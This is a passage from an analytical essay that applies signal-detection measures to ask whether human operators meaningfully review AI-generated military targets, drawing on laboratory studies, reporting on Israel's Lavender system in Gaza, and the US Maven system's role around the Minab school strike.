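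The two designs differ in ways that could easily explain the gap between 10 percent and 58 percent. The cadets had practised with feedback and could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, could not check it, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The robot also repeated its disagreement before they decided whether to fire. Its humanlike manner explains little of the effect, because a text-only version in the online experiment still changed people's minds 65 percent of the time. The results suggest that people defer most when they cannot check for themselves, but no experiment has varied only the ability to check while keeping the same people.

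### A display that makes reviewers stricter

The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to the operator's job in one respect, because the reviewer accepts or rejects a finished recommendation. These are the pooled results for its five language models on 19 tasks, when the customer reviews were not labeled with the restaurant they described.

| Account of the assistant's checking | H | F | d′ | c |
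|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Brief | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim to have rechecked the key point | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The negative values of c show a strong tendency to reject, the opposite of operator B's. As the account grew longer, c moved further towards rejection, while d′ changed little. The recommendations and evidence were the same throughout, so the display alone caused the shift in c.

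The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. With no account of the checking, the models missed about 4 of some 285 errors, and with the detailed account they missed none. Because they missed none, the d′ of 2.66 depends on the usual correction for a perfect score, and the true value could be about 2.0 or higher.

In about 60 percent of the wrongful rejections, the model's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review eliminated that complaint and cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two-thirds. Three of the models still rejected more as the account grew longer, while the other two barely changed. A target folder could have a similar fault if it listed intercepts without showing which building each one concerned. An operator might then reject valid targets for lack of a link, or approve invalid ones by assuming one. The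 experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show which would happen.

### From the laboratory to the strike cell

None of these rates can serve as an operator's catch rate in combat. In both experiments with human participants, people formed their own answer before they saw the machine's. An operator usually starts from the machine's answer, because a nomination is already a claim that the target is valid. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation to reduce overtrust. But their participants had already committed to an answer and still deferred to the machine most of the time. Operators who see the nomination first might therefore defer even more, although they have no earlier answer to abandon.

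The quality of the advice also differs. Half of the advice in the West Point rounds was wrong. If 90 percent of nominations are valid, someone who trusts the machine will usually be right and will have less practice at recognising its mistakes.

The effect of real stakes is hard to predict. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. Fear of killing the wrong person could make a real operator more careful, but fear of letting an attacker escape could make the operator more willing to approve a target. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble military procedure.

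Fatigue probably lowers catch rates, though its effect on trust in software is less clear. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload caught 2 percent fewer planted items after ten minutes, with a steeper decline after that. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limits continuous screening to 20 minutes to prevent such declines. Wilson and colleagues tested their drone operators after a working day of more than 12 hours. The most tired operators trusted the accurate system more, and the inaccurate one less, than the less tired operators did. This is very weak evidence against the assumption that exhausted people simply accept whatever the software proposes, because the study had only 22 operators, split into three levels of fatigue.

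Training may transfer better, since cadets become officers. But cadets are still students. An experienced targeting officer may know the district and each source's usual errors, or may have become used to approving targets. The evidence in a target folder also falls between what participants had in the two human experiments. Some errors are as checkable as a wing tip, while for others the operator has no more evidence than Holbrook's participants had.

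Running the West Point comparison on closed cases would remove several of these differences. Serving officers could review real folders in which one target in ten was invalid, with the machine's nomination already in view. If 30 officers each reviewed 200 folders, they would make 600 decisions on invalid targets and 5,400 on valid ones. The standard error of the group's catch rate would then be about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more if the officers differed widely in skill. The test would also measure F.

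## Do the reports on Lavender show rubber-stamping?

Nobody has published such a test of the Israeli officers who reviewed targets in Gaza. The charge that they rubber-stamped a machine's choices rests mainly on what officers told journalists, starting with +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). Yuval Abraham, reporting for +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to choose people to kill.

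According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Developers had trained it on data about known members to find people who resembled them. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. Other software tracked the marked people and alerted an officer when one went home, and the air force then bombed the house.

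### What the 10 percent error rate measures

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. The staff found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and the army then authorised its sweeping use.

As an audit of raw nominations, this check estimates only the invalid share π. If the staff checked 200 people and found 10 percent invalid, the true π could plausibly be between 7 and 15 percent. With 500 people, the range would be 8 to 13 percent. On a list of 37,000 people, the wider range would mean Lavender wrongly marked between about 2,400 and 5,500.

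That calculation assumes that the sample resembled the full list, which is doubtful. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said 37,000 was the peak, and that on days when officers ran short of targets they attacked at a lower threshold. People with lower scores look less like known militants, so more of them are probably invalid. Suppose Lavender marked 20,000 people at the threshold the staff had checked, 10 percent of them wrongly, and a lower threshold added another 17,000, 30 percent of them wrongly. About 19 percent of the whole list would then be invalid.

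The article also doesn't make clear what the staff counted as an error. It first describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but later says that the wrong 10 percent were not members of its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and police. Suppose the staff checked 300 people and confirmed 270 as affiliated with Hamas, but 45 of those were police officers or civil defence workers. If a valid target has to belong to the military wing, 75 of the 300, or 25 percent, would be invalid. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, so the software may have learned to flag people like them.

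The officers also did not explain what evidence the staff used. One source said that people in Gaza change phones all the time during war, give them to a friend or a wife, or lose them, so no automatic method can reliably match numbers to people. If the staff consulted the same phone records as the software, they would have confirmed its mistakes, and 10 percent would be too low even by their own definition.

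The 10 percent figure also covers only whether Lavender had marked the right person. +972 Magazine reports that officers sometimes bombed a family's house hours after the man they were tracking had left it. A valid nomination could therefore lead to a strike that killed only other people.

The army could have used the same sample to test its operators. If ordinary reviewers had judged 300 of these files without seeing the staff's verdicts, and 30 of the files were invalid, the army could have estimated the reviewers' catch rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Nobody has reported that the army tried this.

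### What can an operator catch by checking only for men?

B. said that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target" and review dozens a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said that the only required check for alleged junior militants was that the person was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. could usually tell this from a voice.

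The 20 seconds limited how much evidence B. could consult, but we can't calculate his d′ from the review time. His instructions seem to have kept the reviews short more than the number of targets did, because 60 reviews of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes, though he may have had plenty of other work.

The male-only check is more informative than the time, because it specifies what evidence the operator used. Invalid nominations arise from several types of error. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of them and the operator catches a proportion hᵢ of that type, the overall catch rate is

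H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Checking that the target is a man catches an error only if the person targeted by mistake is a woman. The types of error in this table come from the officers' accounts, but the numbers are invented.

| Why the nomination is invalid | Share of invalid nominations (w) | Catch rate (h) | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman now has the phone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
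| A male relative or stranger now has the phone | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The man is a police officer or civil defence worker | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| The man has the same name as a militant | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| All invalid nominations | 1.00 | | 0.09 |

Suppose there are 1,000 nominations, 100 of them invalid. The operator catches 9 of the invalid ones and also rejects 2 of the 900 valid ones because, in each case, the militant's wife was using his phone. F is then about 0.002 and d′ is about 1.5, well above zero, so the operator's approvals depend slightly on validity.

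But d′ is misleading here because it is calculated on the assumption that suspicion comes in degrees. On that assumption, an operator with a d′ of 1.5 could catch 77 percent of invalid targets by moving to a neutral criterion. This operator couldn't, because the check provides no evidence that distinguishes one man from another. The operator's sensitivity among men is zero, so an order to be stricter would only make the operator reject men at random.

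The real shares are unknown. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". If so, the check missed more than half of the invalid targets. However, B. may have heard mainly about mistakes that had already passed the check, and few of those would involve women. It also isn't clear how he learned of the mistakes. +972 Magazine reports that, to save time, the army stopped assessing strikes on junior targets marked by AI, and that officers often didn't know whether the target himself had died.

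### Instructions and pressure

The officers said they were not required to find out why Lavender had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. This is evidence of what the procedure required, but an officer could still have done either voluntarily. They also said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's choice as an order. If they really could not refuse, their ability to recognise invalid targets made no difference to which targets were approved.

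B. also said that superiors shouted at his team to bring them more targets, which probably raised the officers' criterion for rejecting one.

No one has published an approval rate for Lavender's nominations. Without one, we cannot calculate even the upper limit that an approval rate and π would set on the catch rate, let alone H, F and d′. B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of civilian harm, so even a published rate might combine rejections based on doubts about the man with rejections based on the number of people in his house.

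### The Israeli military's reply

The military's statement, published in full by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. The military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. Under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own additional restrictions.

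Much of this is compatible with what the officers said. They were describing what they did, which can differ from what a directive requires of analysts. Officers could also have treated a list of candidates as a list of confirmed operatives. The word "database" has some support too. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, cites 16 soldiers and officials who said that Israel kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, including one code-named Lavender.

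The denial that Lavender predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants. +972 also obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a machine that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. A database can contain predicted scores, so the descriptions of Lavender as a database and as a predictive system may both be partly right.

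The statement also uses the broad legal view of who may be attacked, so any error rate the military calculated would be lower than one based on the narrow view.

The military could support its account by releasing the directives in force in late 2023, including any order that followed the sample check. A log of the sources other than Lavender that each analyst opened before approving a target would be stronger evidence. The military told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender. If that happened, the log should contain approvals that superiors reversed for this reason. These records could show that analysts examined the targets independently. To show that analysts could tell valid targets from invalid ones, the military would still need to know which targets were valid in a sample of both approvals and rejections.

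### What later investigations found

The Washington Post and the New York Times published investigations in December 2024. Each found more checking than +972 had described, but also cases with as little checking or less.

| Investigation | People interviewed | Fullest wartime check described | Weakest check described |
|---|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine | 6 intelligence officers | Individual verification of senior commanders | The person is male |
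| The Washington Post | More than a dozen people | Up to five hours of vetting | No corroboration at all |
| Kingsley | More than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of them involved in targeting | Overhearing the person discuss his role in Hamas's military wing | The person is listed in Lavender |

Two people told the Post that before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said "they sometimes cut all the work".

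Dropping these requirements could greatly reduce the catch rate. Suppose each piece of intelligence independently exposes 40 percent of invalid nominations. Requiring two pieces would catch 64 percent of them, requiring one would catch 40 percent, and dropping the requirement entirely would catch none. The drop would be smaller if the second piece usually came from the same faulty record as the first.

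At least eight officers told the New York Times that the amount of verification varied between units. Three said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. The military denied that this was its policy. Any single catch rate for the Israeli military would therefore be an average of very different practices. For example, if units that accepted Lavender's listings without further checks handled a third of nominations and caught no invalid targets, while the other units caught 60 percent, the overall rate would be 40 percent.

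In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing the Post, they suggest that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. The Post reports that vetting took between three minutes and five hours, so even the shortest review in that range was nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. But the range applies to analysts who were required to vet targets, and the same article reports strikes with no corroboration and periods when the only check was whether the target was male. The Post therefore supports the claim that very short reviews were not universal, but it doesn't show that +972 was wrong about the units its sources described.

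The second half of the footnote doesn't contradict +972 either. Commanders who accept a 10 percent error rate and ask officers to check only that a target is male have chosen a confidence level. Their choice shifts much of the responsibility from the officer to the commander, but it doesn't help the officer catch more invalid targets.

According to the Post, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the army's target centre early in the war. If half of them had reviewed Lavender's nominations for eight hours a day over six weeks, they could have spent about 80 minutes on each of the 37,000 people. This calculation is rough, since the soldiers also had to review buildings and locate people, but it suggests that the length of the list did not by itself make careful review impossible.

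Extra time would not have fixed every problem. Six officers told the New York Times that the databases sometimes held outdated information. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, quotes an intelligence officer who had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. But listening to the original call took an extra step, and an officer who skipped it had little chance of noticing a mistranslation.

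A second signature might not have helped much. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders didn't say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who wanted to examine the algorithm's findings more closely couldn't tell which they were.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures. The Post describes it as an umbrella system that also draws on the results of other programs, including Lavender. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine generated 100 a day.

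OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. The military said the Gospel had helped it identify fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Neither the number of strikes nor the speed of target production measures how well anyone reviewed the targets. According to the Post, an intelligence analyst vets the Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. The main reports give no sampled error rate for the Gospel and describe no minimum check as specific as the one for Lavender, so they provide even less evidence about the Gospel's operators than about Lavender's.

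### How far do the legal and military analyses reconcile the accounts?

*Expedient or Reckless* (2024), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, tries to reconcile the opposing accounts of Lavender. It cites a description of the system as a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine" and the military's reply that it is just a database. The simplest way to reconcile the accounts is to assume that the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what happened in some units. This fits the New York Times's finding that practice varied, but it doesn't establish how often officers broke the written rules or whether someone senior had told them to.

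RUSI, a British defence think tank, published *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* nearly nine months into the war. In it, an analyst who had first argued that the Gospel played a fairly limited role in targeting found that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. According to the article, the evidence suggests that AI was used more for speed than for accuracy. A preference for speed could have raised the officers' criterion for rejecting targets, or lowered their sensitivity by leading them to leave evidence unread.

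Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that this risks violating the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. If the data were faulty, π was probably high, and even a careful officer might have found little in the file to reveal an error. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that AI had greatly increased pace but not, in his view, quality. None of these analyses estimates how many invalid targets the human reviewers caught.

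### How good is the testimony?

In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says he usually finds sources through chains of introductions. When he has only testimony, he wants at least three people to confirm a claim, and often four or five. He also says his investigations focus on exposing war crimes.

This is a reasonable way to find out whether a practice existed, but it can't show how common the practice was. Suppose 5 of 30 units accepted Lavender's recommendations without checking them. A reporter who followed introductions from one officer in those units could easily find six people who described this practice and never meet anyone from the other 25.

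Some claims also have more support than others. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, while four of Abraham's sources gave the figure of 37,000. The male-only check appears in both +972 and the Post, and the three officers in the New York Times describe something similar. These reports may not be independent, because the sources are anonymous and the same person could have spoken to more than one publication. Anyone interviewed after April 2024 could also have read Abraham's article. The Guardian's original coverage adds little independent support, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024). But the New York Times interviewed more than 100 people, and it would be surprising if its three officers were all among Abraham's six sources.

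The sources' differing attitudes make their accounts more credible. Some were appalled by what they had done. Others defended it, including one who said that verifying junior militants was not worth the manpower. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Hostility to the army is a poor explanation for the claims if people who approved of the procedure described it the same way. B.'s remark that he added nothing is also unflattering to him, although it conveniently shifts blame to the machine and whoever ordered its use.

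Military censorship adds another uncertainty. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Israeli outlets must submit any news involving the army to a censor. Abraham says the censor can delete individual lines, and +972 isn't allowed to reveal where this has happened. If the article doesn't mention a further check, readers can't be sure whether none existed or the censor removed the reference to it. The censor's permission to publish also doesn't mean the military accepts a claim as true.

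The sources disagree most about the period in which targets got only a minimal check. Several told Abraham that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If both accounts are exactly right, the automatic use of the lists barely overlapped with the mass bombing. But Abraham says in the podcast that checking whether the target was male was the only supervision of Lavender's choices for "many, many months". So it is unclear whether the minimal check applied to a small fraction of the 37,000 people or to most of them.

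### A membership list that could test the reviews

A later leak suggests that the military has some of the missing ground truth. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (August 2025) describes an Israeli intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the two groups' military wings. Sources said the list came from the groups' internal documents. By May 2025, when the death toll in Gaza was 53,000, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of the people listed.

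The 83 percent is the share of the dead who were civilians, not an estimate of π. If every strike had killed one correctly identified militant and five civilians near him, 83 percent of the dead would be civilians even though every nomination was valid. The death count also includes people killed by ground troops.

The list of names is more useful because it covers people whether or not an officer approved a strike on them. Investigators could look up everyone Lavender had marked and compare the approved nominations with the rejected ones. In the invented example above, 9 of the 11 rejected people and 91 of the 989 approved people would not be on the list. Investigators could then calculate a catch rate of 9 percent without visiting any strike sites.

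The result would depend on the accuracy of the list, which may omit some fighters and include people who had left the groups. If anyone added names because Lavender had marked them, the list would repeat Lavender's errors. The journalists saw only totals and couldn't verify the captured documents. The military didn't dispute their figures at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without further explanation. Its second statement confirmed that it uses documents from the armed groups to count the dead.

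In September 2025, +972 Magazine reported that, according to classified army data, only one in four of some 6,000 people detained in Gaza were militants. That proportion doesn't establish Lavender's error rate either, since soldiers may detain someone on much weaker suspicion than a strike would require.

### Which kind of rubber stamp?

The reports provide strong evidence that, for part of the war, some Israeli units let officers approve strikes on alleged junior militants without independently checking Lavender's choice. The military's denials mostly concern its directives and policy, and it has released no records of what officers in those units did.

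There is also fairly good evidence, though only for some decisions, of rubber-stamping in the stricter sense of approval that doesn't depend on validity. An official procedure usually can't establish an operator's sensitivity, but in this case several people say that officers used only one piece of evidence, which can't distinguish a militant from another man. If their accounts are accurate, approvals of male targets under this procedure didn't depend on whether the targets were valid, except when an officer looked further on his own initiative.

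It is unknown how many people died after a review of this kind, or how many invalid targets the more careful units caught. The effect of shortening the reviews is also unclear. B. said that his team checked Lavender's choices at first, but nobody has reported how many mistakes those checks found. If they found many, dropping them probably led to strikes on people the officers would have spared. But restoring the longer reviews would have done little good without better evidence if the checks found few mistakes because the files only repeated Lavender's own evidence.

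## What do the reports on Maven and the Minab school strike add?

The Lavender reports describe how officers reviewed targets but trace few individual decisions. For the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, little is public about how users review nominations, but journalists have reconstructed in some detail how the military came to approve one invalid target, a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab.

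### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone footage with software for objects such as vehicles. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner. The project produced the Maven Smart System, which puts many streams of intelligence on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. At US Central Command, the system drew on 179 sources in 2024. Software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user can then select the target, compare the weapons within reach, order the strike and watch the result without switching programs.

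CSIS says that analysts remain responsible for validating the software's labels, but a target can be invalid even when its label is correct. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press, but the military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, correctly validating the label "vehicle" would not have shown that the men inside were farm workers.

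The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest test. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Planners had chosen many of the targets long before, so the rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each one. An exercise series gives a better clue to the human effort. According to CSIS, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is about a hundredth of the staff, but the time spent analysing each target may have fallen by less, because Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, said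 that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people analysing full-time, and the analysis per target fell to about a third. CSIS also says the system need not sacrifice rigour or judgement, but it gives figures only for speed and doesn't report how many errors were caught.

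Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (The Washington Post, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). His statement covers who approves targets but not how well they do it.

### The school in Minab

The school's building once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite images examined by The Washington Post indicate that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's target database, still labelled the building as part of the base. According to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, officers at Central Command reportedly drew up coordinates from that label without checking it against current imagery.

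The strike came during school hours on the first morning of the war. Airwars later identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and put the death toll between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that a US intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and added that the people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

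*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officials had also received more general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

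Two other safeguards might have caught the error. One is vetting, an optional check on whether a folder describes its target correctly. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone started it. The other is the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the centre's work on updating such lists. He also said the list was well known to be out of date while he worked there, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation.

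The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has been slow to release its findings. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that the investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to a need to look further into failures going back years.

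Central Command had also not ordered the third stage of battle damage assessment by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, while the official said the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the school report had been nearly finished for months and would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

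Most of the details therefore come from anonymous officials, who don't agree on everything. One person told The Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. The claim that the entry was outdated is the best supported, because satellite images confirm that the site had changed and several news organisations heard about the entry from their own sources.

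### Was AI or human error to blame?

According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as "human error in wartime". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the same case in more detail. The base was a fixed site that the military had probably added to a list compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that software would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

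Other accounts give AI a larger role. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. But it also quotes a former official who warned against assuming that Maven was involved in this strike. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), Bloomberg's sources said in September that the Pentagon inquiry had identified a chain of failures, including compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

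These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Maven can't have created the false entry, because the site changed before the project existed. But it could have taken the entry from the database, ranked it and displayed it beside thousands of well-founded ones. If it did, Just Security suggests, the software may have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". Investigators could settle much of the dispute by publishing what the screen showed for this building, including when it was last verified.

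Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, considers the dispute a distraction from a badly designed decision process. That seems right for preventing mistakes, but for judging the reviewers, it matters whether the software hid the age of the entry or displayed it and nobody acted.

### One miss and no denominator

The Minab school strike shows that review failed at least once, which is enough to refute the White House's statement, reported by Klare, that all 13,000 targets were legitimate. We can't use the strike to estimate what share of invalid targets reviewers catch, because nobody outside the military knows how many other invalid targets were nominated or how many of those reviewers rejected.

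The public record of the Minab strike would be the same whether reviewers caught nearly all invalid nominations or none. Suppose they received 100 invalid nominations in those 38 days. If they rejected 99 and approved only the school, their catch rate was 99 percent. If they approved all 100, and the other 99 were disused sheds and empty offices, their catch rate was zero.

The case also came to light because so many children died. A mistaken strike on an empty building would probably have gone unnoticed, so we can't assume that outdated entries are the most common source of invalid targets either. Buildings that change from military to civilian use often fill with people, so outdated entries may be unusually likely to cause disasters that get investigated.

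How the failure happened is more informative than the fact that it happened, because the gap between the analyst's tool and the target database was not unique to Minab. The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Any correction recorded only in one of those databases could also fail to reach the target database.

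Central Command could estimate how often this happens by drawing 300 of the struck targets at random and comparing each database entry with imagery from the week before the strike. If 3 of the 300 proved invalid, the share among all struck targets would plausibly be between 0.3 and 3 percent, or roughly 40 to 380 of the 13,000. Estimating reviewers' catch rate would also require a sample of the nominations they rejected.

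### Could the reviewers have seen the error?

An operator can approve an invalid target despite contrary evidence on the screen, or because the screen shows no sign of a mistake. Crootof describes an example of the first kind of error. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, marked an Iranian airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the symbol, including the aircraft's size, but they shot it down and killed 290 people. Better use of that data could have prevented the attack.

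A reviewer who saw only the Minab folder may have had no such chance. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Just Security makes the same point about the military lawyers: their review would not have exposed the mistake if it started from the DIA's label. As with the Belgrade embassy, more approvals based on the same record would have added little.

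By contrast, the commanders whom CNN's sources describe reportedly knew that the intelligence was old, but not that this particular building was a school. A warning that intelligence is old is weak evidence against any one target, since most old entries for fixed military sites are presumably still correct. But it is a good reason to check the target again, an option that the simple model of approving or rejecting leaves out.

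A hypothetical example shows how much that option matters. Of 1,000 nominations, 20 are invalid. 500 of the nominations carry a warning that their intelligence is old, including 18 of the 20 invalid ones.

| Response to the warnings | Invalid rejected | Valid rejected | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| Reject every target with a warning | 18 of 20 | 482 of 980 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
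| Check those targets against new imagery | 15 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 0.75 | 0.005 | 3.2 |

No commander would give up half the target list to avoid 18 mistakes. But checking the 500 doubtful entries would catch most of those mistakes, and would lose only 5 valid targets and add some delay. People who skip that check have decided not to collect the evidence, rather than misread it, and their decision lowers the sensitivity of everyone who reviews the targets afterwards.

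If CNN's sources are right, this is a better description of Minab than rubber-stamping by an individual reviewer. Nobody has reported who gave the final approval, whether that person saw any of the alerts, or how long they spent on the folder. The Washington Post reports that a three-star commander usually gives such approvals.

### Would the changes to Maven help?

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

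Refreshing the list would mainly lower the share of invalid targets, because analysts would remove outdated ones before an operator saw them. The operator's catch rate might even drop, because the remaining invalid targets would probably be harder to spot.

Open-source intelligence could raise operators' sensitivity because it can contradict the target folder. The school had been online for years, and Albergotti mentions that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. Seeing a school's name next to the words "naval facility" would give an operator a reason to stop that the DIA's record alone would not. Open-source intelligence would help less with a target that has no public trace, such as a private house.

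The effect of the flags depends on how people respond to them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are invalid, and the software flags 16 of them but also mistakenly flags 98 of the 980 valid ones. Operators would see about six false alarms for every correct flag. They could catch most of the 16 by checking each flagged target against an independent source, but if they learn that flags are usually wrong and dismiss them, the catch rate would not change. The precedent is discouraging, since the target-development platform reportedly had alerts before Minab and commanders bypassed them.

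The Yeshiva World also reports that Maven can't correct the authoritative databases by itself. If an analyst confirms an anomaly in Maven and nobody changes the database, the correction will be in much the same position as the 2019 note. The Decoder reports that MARS, a replacement for the old database, is years behind schedule.

The military could measure the effect by testing the old and new screens on the same closed cases. The accounts of the overhaul don't mention such a test.

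### Somalia before and after Maven

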